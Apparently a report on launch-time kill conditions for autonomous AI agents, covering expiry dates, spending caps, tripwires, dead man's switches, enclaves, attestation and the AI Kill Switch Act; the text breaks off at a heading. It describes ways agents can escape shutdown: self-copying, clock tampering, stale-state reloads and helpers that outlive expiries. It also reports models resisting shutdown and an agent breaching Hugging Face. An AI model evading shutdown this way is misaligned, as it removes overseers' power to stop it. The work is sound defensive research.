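# Launch-time kill conditions, expiry dates and dead man's switches for autonomous agents

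## Why an agent's end would be fixed at launch

A launch-time kill condition is a rule, set when someone deploys a software agent, that later shuts the agent down without any further human decision. The trigger may be a date, a sum of money, a forbidden kind of behaviour or a period of human silence. These rules matter mainly because some builders now release AI agents that nobody, including the builders, can control after launch, so any means of stopping such an agent must be in place before it starts.

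### Agents that run without their owners

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions as well as producing text. Most current agents run a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in a loop in which the model plans a step, carries it out through a tool such as a browser or a payment service, reads the result and plans again. In the podcast interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain describes agency as a matter of degree, set by three dials. The first is how far the program works out its own means to a general goal. The second is how far its words cause things to happen outside the chat window, such as a pizza order or a trade. The third, which Zittrain calls "set-it-and-forget-it", is whether the program keeps going without anyone prompting it.

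Zittrain points out that a subscription lapses unless someone renews it, and that the payments leave a trail back to a person. An agent with enough money behind it avoids this check because it needs no renewal. Its owner could endow it "like a cemetery plot" and walk away, or buy ten years of computing in advance, much as people already reserve domain names for ten years. In his example, somebody spends $500 on an agent that harasses a named person wherever that person appears online, posing as a crowd, and the agent continues long after its owner has forgotten the grudge. Writing in 2024, Zittrain gave no actual case of a forgotten AI agent. His nearest precedent was the Morris worm of 1988, which spread through the early internet much further than its author had intended. One of his proposed remedies was a "time to live", an idea borrowed from internet routing that would limit the number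 of steps an agent can take.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) extends the same worry to agents that live on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in identical copies so that no single party can alter or halt it. An agent's owner can die, lose the key to the agent, or be an online organisation whose members have drifted away. The ledger does not show whether an inactive owner has died. Running out of money does not permanently end an agent either, because it only freezes, and anyone who adds money to its wallet decades later restarts it.

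Their speculative design work answers with a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They then attack the standard themselves, with forged proofs of death and an agent that invents a human heir for itself. Early on, they set termination aside because "there is no off switch to inherit". They do not consider an end written in at launch, which would need neither an heir nor an inherited switch.

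### Why builders give up control

The fullest evidence on motives comes from *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), which draws on interviews with thirteen people who had deployed such agents and on ten recorded talks. The main reason these builders gave was distrust of people. One developer said that buyers of an agent's crypto tokens feel safer when the agent alone holds the private key, the secret number that authorises payments from a wallet, because no founder can then sell everything and disappear. Another asked how anyone depositing money with an agent could know that its operator had not left a back door. Others objected to the power of central platforms and wanted agents that no single company could edit or censor.

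The sample is small, and Hu and colleagues found part of it through interviewees' contacts. The interviews therefore document builders' arguments for these agents but cannot show how many users want them.

Profit and curiosity are also motives for releasing self-sovereign agents. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the term for an agent that earns its own running costs and can move or copy itself without human help. They argue that a developer may earn more from an agent that doesn't depend on any single platform, because account suspensions and policy changes are among the main risks to deployed agents. They also expect some people to release agents as open-ended experiments, which they compare to the early days of Bitcoin and the World Wide Web.

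That expectation already has some support. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, reports in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that he has met people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some called it performance art, while others argued that mere computation can never be unsafe. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes a milder experiment called TEE_HEE, an agent given sole control of its own Twitter account to prove that no human was controlling it.

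Not all of these motives rule out a fixed end. A depositor who fears a dishonest operator wants to know that nobody can interfere at will, and an expiry date that everyone could read beforehand does not give anyone that power. The middle position could therefore suit such depositors, but someone whose whole aim is a program that runs for ever will refuse any end.

### Enclaves and remote attestation

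Builders usually give up control of an agent by running it in an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a processor, designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. Intel, AMD and ARM each have a version. The processor seals the enclave's memory off from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. An agent inside can generate its own wallet key and account passwords, and its deployer (the person or group that launches it) never sees them. The enclave protects only secrecy and integrity, so the machine's owner can still unplug it. Builders who want permanence therefore use networks of computers with many separate owners.

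Remote attestation lets an outsider check what program an enclave is running. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs a statement containing it. The outsider computes the hash of the published code and compares the two. A match shows that the enclave is running the published code, provided one trusts the chip and its maker. It does not show that the program will behave well. The language model inside it can still produce false statements or be manipulated by a message, and Hu and colleagues see a paradox in sealing such an unreliable component where nobody can correct it. If a kill condition is part of the attested program, outsiders can read it before they deal with the agent, and they can look for any private switch the deployer has kept alongside it.

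### From a live off switch to no stop at all

Most agents today have a live off switch, which lets a person or organisation stop the agent at will after launch. The owner can end the process, and Hu and colleagues note that the company supplying the language model can usually stop the agent too, by banning the account. Some builders share control of the switch, so that several key holders must sign together or an organisation's members must vote before anyone can freeze or change the agent.

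A launch-time kill condition goes further by leaving nobody any discretion after release. The deployer makes the last decision before then, and the rule alone determines when the agent stops. Some agents go further still and have no stopping mechanism at all. One developer whom Hu and colleagues interviewed said that it is very difficult to have a kill switch inside an enclave unless somebody deliberately builds one in. On the Ethereum blockchain, the community had to push through a disputed change to the entire network in 2016 to halt a single runaway contract, known as The DAO.

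Fewer agents reach that far end than their publicity suggests. Another interviewee said that most of today's agents collapse once someone cuts off their data feeds or their access to outside services. Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels by how hard they are to stop:

- At the first level a human sponsor pays for everything, and revoking the agent's credentials ends it.
- At the second the agent pays its own way but still depends on one host, which can shut it down whatever its bank balance.
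- At the third it copies itself to new machines faster than anyone removes the old copies.
- At the fourth it also rewrites its own methods as conditions change, and continues whatever its developer may now want.

In April 2026 they knew of only partial examples, and attributed the lack of complete ones to the difficulty of earning a steady living. Ball thinks frontier systems may already have the necessary abilities.

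Hu and colleagues object that a kill switch "defeats the purpose" of these agents because it restores central human control. The objection is sound by the builders' own standards if someone can use the switch while the agent is running. It is much weaker against an expiry date or a spending limit set at launch, which leaves nobody to bribe or threaten once the agent is running. A dead man's switch is an intermediate case, because the people who send the signal can end the agent by withholding it.

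### The contrasting approach: the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would make the live off switch compulsory for the largest AI systems. The companies behind these systems would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order any of those four steps.

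Covered incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and defying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

An official with this power judges what has already happened, and can choose a slowdown over a shutdown if hospitals or power grids depend on the system. Whoever writes a rule fixed at launch has to rely on foresight. But the official's flexibility requires somebody to hold the power, notice the trouble and be trustworthy enough to control the switch, which is what the builders described above want to avoid.

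Even so, the bill relies on definitions written in advance, which may already have missed a case. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test of an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers only incidents outside testing and systems offered to third parties. The draft text is dated 13 July, so the sponsors probably did not write it with this breach in mind.

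Ball uses the same incident to distinguish two words that people often confuse. The agents were "rogue" because they did things no human had approved, but they were not "sovereign", because they ran throughout on OpenAI's own computers and somebody could have shut them down. An agent can also be sovereign and well behaved. Kill conditions fixed at launch are for all sovereign agents, rogue or well behaved, because a deployer cannot know at launch which a given agent will turn out to be.

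The bill would apply to few such agents. It covers a company only if the system took more than $100 million of computing to develop, the company offers the system to others, and the company had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. A hobbyist who seals a freely downloadable model into an enclave would fall far below the revenue threshold. But if an agent rents its model from a covered company, that company would have to keep the means of cutting it off.

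The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted it passed before the next Congress takes over in January.

### The parts of a kill condition

Every kill condition has four parts. The trigger is the fact that should set it off. The measurement is how the system detects that fact. The enforcement point is the component that stops the agent, such as the enclave program, a service that issues keys or a payment system. The effect may be a pause, the loss of the agent's money or keys, or a permanent end. The table gives one typical arrangement for each of the main mechanisms.

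| Mechanism | Trigger | Measurement | Enforcement point | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A set date, duration or number of steps | A clock or counter | Enclave program | The program halts |
| Spending cap | Spending reaches a set limit | A record of payments | Payment system | The agent can buy nothing more |
| Tripwire | The agent behaves in a listed way | A monitor that reads its actions | Program that passes on its actions | Its actions stop and the program halts |
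| Dead man's switch | An expected human signal, the heartbeat, fails to arrive | A check for signed messages before a deadline | Key service | The agent loses the keys it needs |

Spore.fun is a platform on which AI agents issue their own tokens, compete for investors and breed successors. One of its developers told Hu and colleagues that if an agent's market value falls for two weeks, its "health score" triggers and the enclave server stops running it. Taken separately, the parts of this stop rule are the trigger (a fall in price), the measurement (a score based on market data), the enforcement point (the server) and the effect (this copy of the agent stops running).

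Each part works as designed, but the rule is a poor guard against harm because it shuts an agent down for commercial failure. An agent that made money by fraud would pass the test every fortnight. This is a missed shutdown, in which the condition does not fire even though the agent is doing harm. A useful agent whose token lost popularity would be shut down even though it was working properly, which is a false shutdown.

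Whether a shutdown mechanism actually ends the agent deserves as much suspicion as its trigger. Another interviewee, a developer at a cloud provider for such agents, said it is technically very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good and will not start up again elsewhere.

In this report, "dead man's switch" always means a mechanism that stops the agent when its humans fall silent. In thrillers and some discussions of AI, the phrase has a nearly opposite meaning. There it is a mechanism that releases files, moves money or attacks when its maker dies or somebody shuts the system down. Qu and colleagues cite a related example, the 2006 novel *Daemon*, in which a program outlives its creator and brings about the murder of two programmers. The same silence can trigger either kind of switch, but the second kind starts or escalates the agent's activity instead of ending it. A threat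 to retaliate against shutdown also gives everyone a reason to leave the agent running.

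## What carries out the shutdown

A kill condition constrains an agent only if some component carries it out after the deployer gives up control. Outsiders also need a way to check that this component is in place, because a deployer could publish a strict rule and then run a program without it. Enclaves and remote attestation provide that check in several steps, each of which depends on a different assumption.

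### From a written rule to one that outsiders can check

Suppose a deployer wants an agent to halt on 1 March 2027. The deployer writes this rule into the source code, for instance as a test at the start of every cycle of the agent's loop, and publishes the code. The machine runs a compiled file rather than the source code, so outsiders need a way to check that the file was built from the published code. In *Dstack*, Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) describe how they make this possible for the key service of dstack, a framework for running ordinary software inside enclaves. They use a reproducible build, so everyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. They publish the file's hash in a contract on a blockchain so that everyone compares against the same value.

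The hardware then computes the hash for itself. This hash, called the measurement, often covers several layers. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a reference document for internet engineers, gives the example of a read-only chip that measures the start-up software, which then measures the core of the operating system before starting it. A change in any layer produces a different measurement.

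The measurement covers only what the enclave loads at the start, so it matters where the deployer puts the kill condition. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a wrapper, a program that surrounds an agent and handles everything that goes in or comes out. The enclave measures the wrapper first and then loads the developer's agent as a private input, which keeps the developer's prompts secret. The measurement fully protects a kill condition written into such a wrapper, but if the deployer supplies an expiry date or spending limit later, they could change it, for example by setting the year to 2999, without changing the hash.

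In Jin and colleagues' system, the signed statement contains the measurement and a value *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), where *x* is the user's request and *r* is the agent's response, so that nobody can attach the statement to a different exchange. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that an outsider must check that the statement is fresh, as well as checking the signature and the hash. The statement must include a nonce, a number the outsider has just chosen, so that nobody can replay an old statement.

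Jin and colleagues tested their own system with simple tampering, altering a line of the safety filter in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed statement in 100 and the agent's response in another 100. The checks detected every change. The tests covered tampering by a dishonest developer but not attacks on the hardware. Running inside the enclave made the agent's responses 25 to 38 per cent slower, and the machine it needed cost $0.192 an hour, compared with about one cent for an ordinary one.

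### What a matching hash leaves open

A match proves which rule the agent started with, but the attestation is valid even if the rule is a bad one. In the same tests, the safety filter Llama Guard 3 caught 54 per cent of the unsafe material, and only 59 per cent of what it flagged was unsafe. A kill condition triggered by that filter would miss almost half the cases it was written for, and about two in five of its shutdowns would be false alarms.

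The rule also depends on facts from outside the enclave, such as a date, a price or an account balance. Attestation can show that the program received a certain value and applied the rule correctly, but the value may be wrong. An expiry date, for instance, needs a clock that the host cannot set.

The match also doesn't show that the hardware that produced it is secure. Zhou and colleagues designed dstack assuming that attackers will sometimes break an enclave, and they cite a long series of side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from traces such as timing. In Intel's SGX enclaves, one secret built into the processor both identifies the enclave and protects its stored data. The processor's owner cannot replace that secret, so a processor that has leaked it stays vulnerable even after Intel fixes the original flaw. Anyone who obtained the secret could presumably sign a statement that a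 program was running when it was not.

Outsiders must also know what code the hash represents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that if the deployer keeps the code private, a valid attestation shows only that some particular program is running. As a partial remedy, the survey describes having an auditor inspect the private code and tie the audit to the code's hash. Outsiders then rely on the auditor's reading of the kill condition instead of their own.

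A less obvious gap is that an update can remove the kill condition. *PASS* (2026) explains that under dstack, each application has a contract listing the program versions it may run. Anyone who can add a version to that list could add one without the kill condition, and it would pass attestation too. Outsiders therefore need to read the update rule as well as the kill condition. If nobody can change the list, the condition is fixed at launch, but nobody can repair a bug in it.

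Finally, a measurement taken at launch doesn't cover what the agent does later. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a system for supercomputing clusters that would attest whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. This could give a tripwire better evidence, but someone would still have to choose the limits beforehand.

### Who must stay honest and who must stay online

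*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes a language model from the program that acts on its output, which helps in choosing where to enforce a shutdown. When asked to send an email, the model only outputs a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account sends it. Revoking that program's password or closing its account stops it from sending email, whatever the model outputs. A rule that exists only in the model's instructions depends on the model following it. Perez concludes from experiments in which models resisted shutdown that instructions and training alone cannot reliably enforce a stop.

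The simplest place for a kill condition is the agent's own program, outside the model, but on an ordinary machine the owner can delete it. A wrapper puts the rule in a separate program that relays the agent's actions and can refuse to pass them on. This stops the agent only if it has no other way to act. An enclave protects either program from the machine's owner, but users must then trust the chip maker. In Jin and colleagues' test, they had to trust Amazon instead, because its cloud software measured the enclave's code. Jin and colleagues also warn that an agent able to run arbitrary commands inside the enclave might get round the wrapper. They suggest letting developers load only text prompts, which cannot execute.

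A key service enforces the shutdown from another machine. In the sequence *PASS* describes, the agent's program sends its attestation to the service, whose nodes check it and then compute and release a key. The program uses the key to decrypt its saved state and start work. If the service stops releasing the key on a set date, the agent cannot restart or move to a new machine after that. But a program that is already running has the key in memory and can continue until it needs another. To stop a running agent, the service has to issue keys that soon become useless.

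Outside services can also refuse to deal with an agent whose credentials have lapsed. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank that will not transact with a system unless it can verify that system's condition. Hu and Fangting expect control over ownerless agents to eventually take this form, with websites delisting them, issuers of dollar-backed tokens freezing their money and data providers denying them access. They call this quarantine because the agent itself survives. A single refusal may achieve little because, as Perez notes, a program that loses one tool may switch to another. Perez also describes proposals to build the refusal into the processor, which would stop working unless someone periodically renewed its authorisation. This would be much harder to bypass, but whoever grants the renewals could shut the processor down by withholding them.

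| Enforcement point | Who must stay honest | Who must stay online | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own program, no enclave | The machine's owner | Nobody beyond the host | Someone removes the rule and the agent continues |
| Wrapper, no enclave | Whoever runs the wrapper | The wrapper, for the agent to act at all | The agent has a route around it |
| Enclave program | The chip maker, and any cloud provider that does the measuring | The host, whose absence also stops the agent | A flaw in the chip exposes the rule to changes |
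| Key service | Enough of its nodes, and whoever controls the list of approved programs | Enough nodes to compute the key | An outage keeps a healthy agent from restarting |
| Outside services | Every service that the agent could use instead | Whoever checks the credentials | The agent finds a service that does not check |

If a key service breaks down, the agent eventually stops, but if a timer in the agent's own program breaks, the agent keeps running. Chemical plants have long favoured designs that fail safely. Perez describes a common one in which a loss of power or signal drives the process towards a safe state. Birkholz and colleagues describe a computing equivalent, a protected timer that forces a device to reboot unless the timer regularly receives fresh evidence of the device's health.

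The safer direction has a drawback for an agent that nobody controls. A plant's operators can restart it after a false alarm, but the deployer of a sealed agent may have kept no way to restart it. A week's outage at a key service could permanently end an agent that was working properly. I would still choose this direction for an agent able to do serious damage, and the opposite for one that posts jokes.

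### What "terminated" can mean

People use the word "terminated" for several outcomes, most of which are easy to reverse. Stopping the process ends the agent's activity on one machine, but anyone who has the program can start it again elsewhere. If the agent's credentials lapse, the program keeps running but services that require them refuse its requests, and whoever issued the credentials can issue new ones. Moving the agent's funds elsewhere leaves it unable to pay for anything until somebody sends it more money. Deleting its data erases its memory unless somebody kept a backup, and may also destroy records that investigators would need.

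Erasing a key can be final. Nobody can guess a wallet key, and the ledger accepts no payment without a signature made from it. Once the only copy is gone, the money is still visible on the ledger, but nobody can move it, not even the agent, its deployer or a court. If an agent stores its memory in encrypted form, erasing the only copy of the key makes every copy of the memory unreadable at once, so nobody has to track the copies down.

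All this works only if there is no second copy of the key, and builders often have good reasons to want one. Zhou and colleagues criticise Intel's SGX design because it ties stored data to one processor, so no other machine can read it. Dstack avoids this by having a network of nodes manage a root key. In the simpler version, every node holds the whole root key, and one surviving node is enough to recover it. In the more secure version, each node holds a share, and a set number of nodes must cooperate.

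The key for each application then follows from a formula given in *PASS*:

*application key* = HMAC(*root key*, *application identifier*)

HMAC is a standard function that always gives the same output for the same two inputs, so the service can recompute this key after the agent wipes its own copy. A deployer who wants the shutdown to be permanent has to give the agent at least one key that the service cannot recompute, such as a wallet key made inside the enclave and never stored elsewhere. With such a key, however, a failed hard disk or power supply could end the agent early.

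Proving that a key has been erased is harder than erasing it. Nous Research observes that a developer's promise to "forget" a password is impossible to verify, since anyone who has seen it could have copied it without leaving a trace. An enclave helps if the key has never left it. Outsiders can then check in the attested code that the program creates the key itself, has no instruction for exporting it and overwrites it at the end. They must still assume that the chip kept the key secret and that nobody can reload an older saved state that still contains the key. Dstack includes counters that can only increase, to guard against such reloading.

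No such argument applies to a key that the deployer held even briefly before launch, or to published code and freely downloadable models. Anyone may already have copies of the code and models, and a copy could serve as the agent's successor, although it would lack the original's wallet and accounts.

The order of the steps matters too. An agent that erases its wallet key before transferring its funds strands the money, and one that loses its credentials while it has open orders cannot cancel them. Perez notes that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but does not define one. For an agent, a reasonable sequence would be to stop taking on work, close or hand over whatever is pending, move the funds and only then erase the keys. No sequence can recall messages already sent or payments already made.

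### TEE_HEE: a timer that returned control

TEE_HEE, a Twitter agent built by members of Nous Research and the Teleport project, went live on 29 October 2024, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*. It ran on dstack in an Intel enclave, and its builders gave it a seven-day timer.

They first had to hand over an account they had opened themselves. The enclave ran a web browser and prompted them for the password to an email account. It confirmed that the account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it generated internally. It then did the same with the Twitter account, linked that account to the email address, and removed all phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions. It then obtained an access token, which let the agent post every 30 minutes.

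The attestation came immediately after the password change and included the name of the Twitter account. The published program could produce an attestation with that name only after taking over the account, so the attestation was evidence that the builders had locked themselves out. It also covered the whole software image and its start-up settings, so outsiders could find the timer by reading the code.

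Seven days after launch, the program was to print the account's credentials in a debug log. A human administrator could then recover the account or pass it to a new AI owner. As in a true expiry, the trigger was a duration and the enclave program enforced it, but Nous Research describes no step that halted the agent, which could go on posting. The agent did lose exclusive control of the account, so the attestation could no longer prove whether a new tweet came from the agent or the administrator. The administrator could presumably also have silenced the agent by changing the password and revoking its token, but that would have taken a new human decision.

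The host had such a switch all along. The enclave had no administrator login, but its operators could stop the whole virtual machine or, as the builders pointed out, unplug the single computer that ran it. They could therefore end the agent at any moment during its week of independence, even though they could not steer it. An early power cut might also have locked everyone out of the Twitter account, unless the machine had saved the new password in a form it could read after restarting.

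The agent also depended on OpenRouter, an outside service that handled its queries to the language model. The builders acknowledged that they trusted OpenRouter to run those queries faithfully. OpenRouter could have left the agent with nothing to post by refusing them.

A host's power to unplug a machine is a useful backup to any kill condition because it works even if the condition contains a mistake. However, the host must know what the machine is running and be willing to act, and unplugging it ends the agent only if the agent has no other machine to run on. A host can also abuse this power by unplugging a well-behaved agent or demanding payment not to.

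### When the platform changes the ending

A shutdown mechanism written into an agent can change after launch even if nobody modifies the agent. For years, contracts on Ethereum, which are programs that the blockchain runs, could include an instruction called SELFDESTRUCT. *Ethereum Evolved* (Keel, 2023) explains that this instruction sent a contract's money to a chosen address and deleted the contract's code and stored data. Its designers intended it for removing contracts that nobody needed any more.

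A change called EIP-6780 removed most of that effect. The instruction still sends the money, but the contract's code and data stay unless it destroys itself in the same transaction that created it. The Ethereum Foundation's *Dencun Mainnet Announcement* (2024) scheduled the change for 13 March 2024 and listed it as one of three in that upgrade that could affect existing software. Operators who did not update their software would end up on a separate, incompatible chain.

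In 2023, a deployer could have put an agent's wallet under the control of a contract that would run SELFDESTRUCT at the first call after 1 January 2025. Under the old rules, that call would have emptied the contract and removed it. Under the new rules, the call empties the contract but leaves it in place, and the contract may be able to act again if someone sends it more money. The deployer's code hasn't changed, so its hash still matches the published version, even though the platform's new rules have changed what the code does.

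Ethereum's developers made the change because many considered the instruction dangerous, and because a planned new way of storing the ledger's data would have made the old deletion impossible. Keel expected little disruption but conceded that contracts relying on the instruction might behave unsafely. *EIP-4760*, an alternative Ethereum Improvement Proposal, warned that the change could surprise the many developers who do not follow such decisions closely. It would have raised the price of the instruction steeply over about four months so that regular users would notice in time. The price rise would give no useful warning if an agent's deployer had left, or if its shutdown routine ran only once.

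*EIP-8246* (Bylica, 2026) proposes a further change, which would remove a remaining quirk that lets a contract destroy its own money along with itself. Part of the case for removal is that almost nobody uses the quirk. A replay of Ethereum's history found two instances since the 2024 upgrade, compared with 54 before it. Shutdown routines are likely to rely on rarely used features like this one, which a platform can alter with few complaints. A safer design records the shutdown in the contract's own data and blocks every function from running afterwards. This design uses only ordinary instructions, which the platform could not change without breaking most other contracts.

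## Expiry dates and time-locked shutdown

An expiry date stops an agent at a time its deployer set in advance, whatever the agent has done. This doesn't require judging the agent's behaviour, so it works even if nobody has noticed a fault. However, it also stops agents that are working properly, and it lets faulty ones run until the date. The program also has to detect that the date has arrived, which is harder when somebody else owns the machine.

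### Dates, durations and steps

Deployers can limit an agent's life by calendar date, running time or number of steps. A calendar date, such as 1 March 2027, is the easiest for outsiders to plan around, but the program must be able to check the date. A duration, such as 30 days of running time, requires only a timer, but the deployer has to decide whether the timer continues while the machine is off. If it doesn't, an agent switched off for ten years will still have all its remaining days when it restarts.

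A step limit needs only a counter. An agent limited to 10,000 tool calls stops after the last one, whether that takes an afternoon or several years. Deployers who plan in weeks may therefore get a much shorter or longer run than they intended.

Zittrain's "time to live" would limit how many steps an agent can take. Internet packets have a similar limit. Each carries a number, at most 255, and each router that forwards the packet subtracts one. The router that brings the number to zero discards the packet, so a packet caught between misconfigured routers can't circle forever. In the version that Zittrain and colleagues discuss, an agent would stop after a certain number of steps until a human revived it. Some kinds of agent could have more steps than others. The allowance would also be visible, so websites could be wary of an agent labelled with a million steps.

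The analogy with packets is weakest on enforcement. Routers do the counting for a packet, and no packet can travel without them. Most of an agent's steps happen inside one program, and a website can detect only the few that involve it, so the counter has to sit in the enclave program or in a wrapper that relays every action. Unlike a packet, an agent can also start a helper, which may get a fresh count. Zittrain's limit is also a pause that assumes somebody has the right to revive the agent, so it becomes permanent if nobody has that right and barely limits the agent if anybody does.

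### Leases and the agents that inherit them

Several designs from 2026 apply expiry to an agent's permissions instead of to the agent itself. They grant authority as a lease that lapses after a set time or number of actions unless it is renewed. *Nexus* (2026), a system that connects agents across clouds and small devices, registers each route to a service on a five-second lease. In ten paired trials, routes renewed every two seconds were available at all 240 checks, while routes without renewals disappeared 5.0 to 5.3 seconds after registration. Expiry removed only the route's entry in the register. The trials never contacted the service behind it, which could have kept running.

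Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose shorter leases for more powerful permissions. They divide 60 minutes by a weight, 1 for reading and 3 for writing, so an agent may hold a read permission for 60 minutes and a write permission for 20. The service that issued the permission can withdraw it without the agent's cooperation. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has built the system yet. Parkinson and colleagues also concede that a time limit restricts how long an agent holds a permission but not how much harm it can do in that time, because it can disclose a secret within seconds.

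Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, limit a lease by counting protected actions, which a monitor outside the agent must approve. A lease with a budget of 50 allows 50 such actions and then ends. They note that a system could also have a deadline. Using both seems sensible for an agent that nobody controls, since the deadline would stop it if it acted slowly and the budget would stop it if it acted quickly.

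An expiry means little if an agent can hand its work to a helper that outlives it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, therefore requires that a delegate's time-to-live never exceed its parent's:

τ(child) ≤ τ(parent)

Tallam defines τ as a duration, so this inequality alone leaves a gap. An agent with a ten-day permission could grant a helper another ten days on day nine. The architecture closes the gap by checking the whole chain at every action, so the helper's permission counts only while every permission above it is still valid. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing end dates instead of durations. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds an optional cap on the chain's length, much like a hop count.

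An agent can pass an expiry date to its helpers more safely than a step limit. If an agent that expires on 1 March gives the same date to a hundred helpers, they all stop by 1 March. If an agent with 1,000 steps left gives each of a hundred helpers a limit of 1,000 steps, the helpers can take 100,000 steps in total, even though none exceeds its parent's limit. To keep the total within its own limit, the agent has to divide its remaining steps among its helpers.

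Tallam also forbids open-ended permissions. Long-lived authority must be renewed repeatedly, and each renewal leaves a record. This suits a company that supervises its agents. If an agent has no controller, nobody can decide whether to renew, so the lease works as a fixed expiry date. A deployer could automate the renewals, but then the agent would never expire.

A time limit is sometimes a poor way to end an agent's authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission may outlast its task or lapse in the middle of it. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) instead ends permissions when a specified event occurs. In one example, a coding agent gets permission to edit a second file and loses that permission once the tests pass. In controlled tasks, the system rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its subtask had ended,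 while a comparison system that granted the same permissions but never revoked them allowed all ten. Trusted software decided when a subtask was over, and the agent could not reopen one just by asking. A deployer who wants an agent to end "when the auction closes" would likewise need a check, independent of the agent, that the auction has closed.

An expiry must also stop work already in progress. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that cancellations and timeouts could leave work running in the agent frameworks it measured. It tested a remedy that checks each action at the point where a tool carries it out, outside the framework's control.

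### Where an enclave gets the time

An agent in an enclave can keep its expiry rule secure and still get the date wrong. Processors contain a register called the time stamp counter, which rises at a fixed rate. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first generation of Intel's SGX enclaves could not read this counter directly and had to rely on ordinary software on the machine, which could supply any value. Newer SGX enclaves can read it, but the operating system still controls when they run and can change the counter while they are stopped. *Triad* (2023) adds that when an enclave resumes, it cannot determine how much real time has passed.

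A paused agent does nothing, but if it resumes after its expiry date with a clock that still shows an earlier date, it can keep running. A host that earns rent from the agent has an interest in how long it lives, which breaks the assumption that whoever runs the machine has none. Ordinary clock error hardly matters by comparison, since the standard tolerance for network clocks, 15 microseconds a second, adds up to about eight minutes a year.

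One remedy is a time server that signs its answers. The host carries the messages and cannot forge them, but it can delay them. The usual method of setting a clock over a network assumes that the request and the reply take equally long, and the host can break that assumption by delaying one more than the other. *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, finds the same limit in secure network connections for enclaves, which protect the content of messages but not their timing.

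An enclave can limit the damage by acting only when it has a recent time reading. Bettinger and colleagues describe a system, T3E, that takes readings from a separate security chip and lets the enclave use each one only a limited number of times. If the next reading is late, the enclave stalls, so delay reduces the agent's working time instead of lengthening its life. However, the right number of uses is hard to choose, and an attacker can misconfigure the chip so that its clock runs up to 32.5 per cent fast or slow. At the slow extreme, a 30-day life would last about 44 days.

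Enclaves on several machines can also compare clocks. In Triad, the enclaves adopt whichever clock is furthest ahead. Bettinger and colleagues explain that one compromised machine can therefore push the honest ones arbitrarily far into the future, which would make an agent with an expiry date shut down early. Their own protocol, TriHaRd, lets enclaves check one another's clocks but never adjust them, and it tolerates dishonest hosts on just under half the machines. An enclave that fails the check stops supplying the time, so the deployer must decide in advance what an agent does when it cannot learn the date. The safe choice is for the agent to do nothing until it can.

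Two newer hardware technologies, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine and include safeguards against a host that tampers with the counter. But users must trust a larger body of software, which is harder to audit. A counter also measures only elapsed time, so the program must still get the date from an outside source at least once.

Step limits don't need a clock, but they need a counter that can only increase, like the ones in dstack. Otherwise, someone could reload an older copy of the agent and let it use the same steps again. Proposals for controlling AI chips show how hardware could provide such a counter. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes chips that halt after a licensed number of clock cycles and accept each licence only once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences for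 a set number of operations or memory transfers.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across a chip. Each holds an allowance that starts at zero, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls by one with every operation. At zero, the circuit blocks the part of the chip it guards. In one variant, every licence permanently changes a bit of memory called an antifuse, and about 2,000 of these bits would cover daily licences for five years. A broken network connection could stop licences from reaching a legitimate user, so Petrie suggests making each one last for days. These designs would limit the chip rather than the program, so an agent that moved to an ordinary chip would no longer be bound by the allowance.

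When a clock can't be trusted, the simplest solution is to have another party check the time. A bank or key service can compare the date on the agent's credential with its own clock, which the agent's host cannot change. For example, the deployer can obtain a credential that is valid until 1 March and arrange that nobody can renew it.

### Time-lock cryptography

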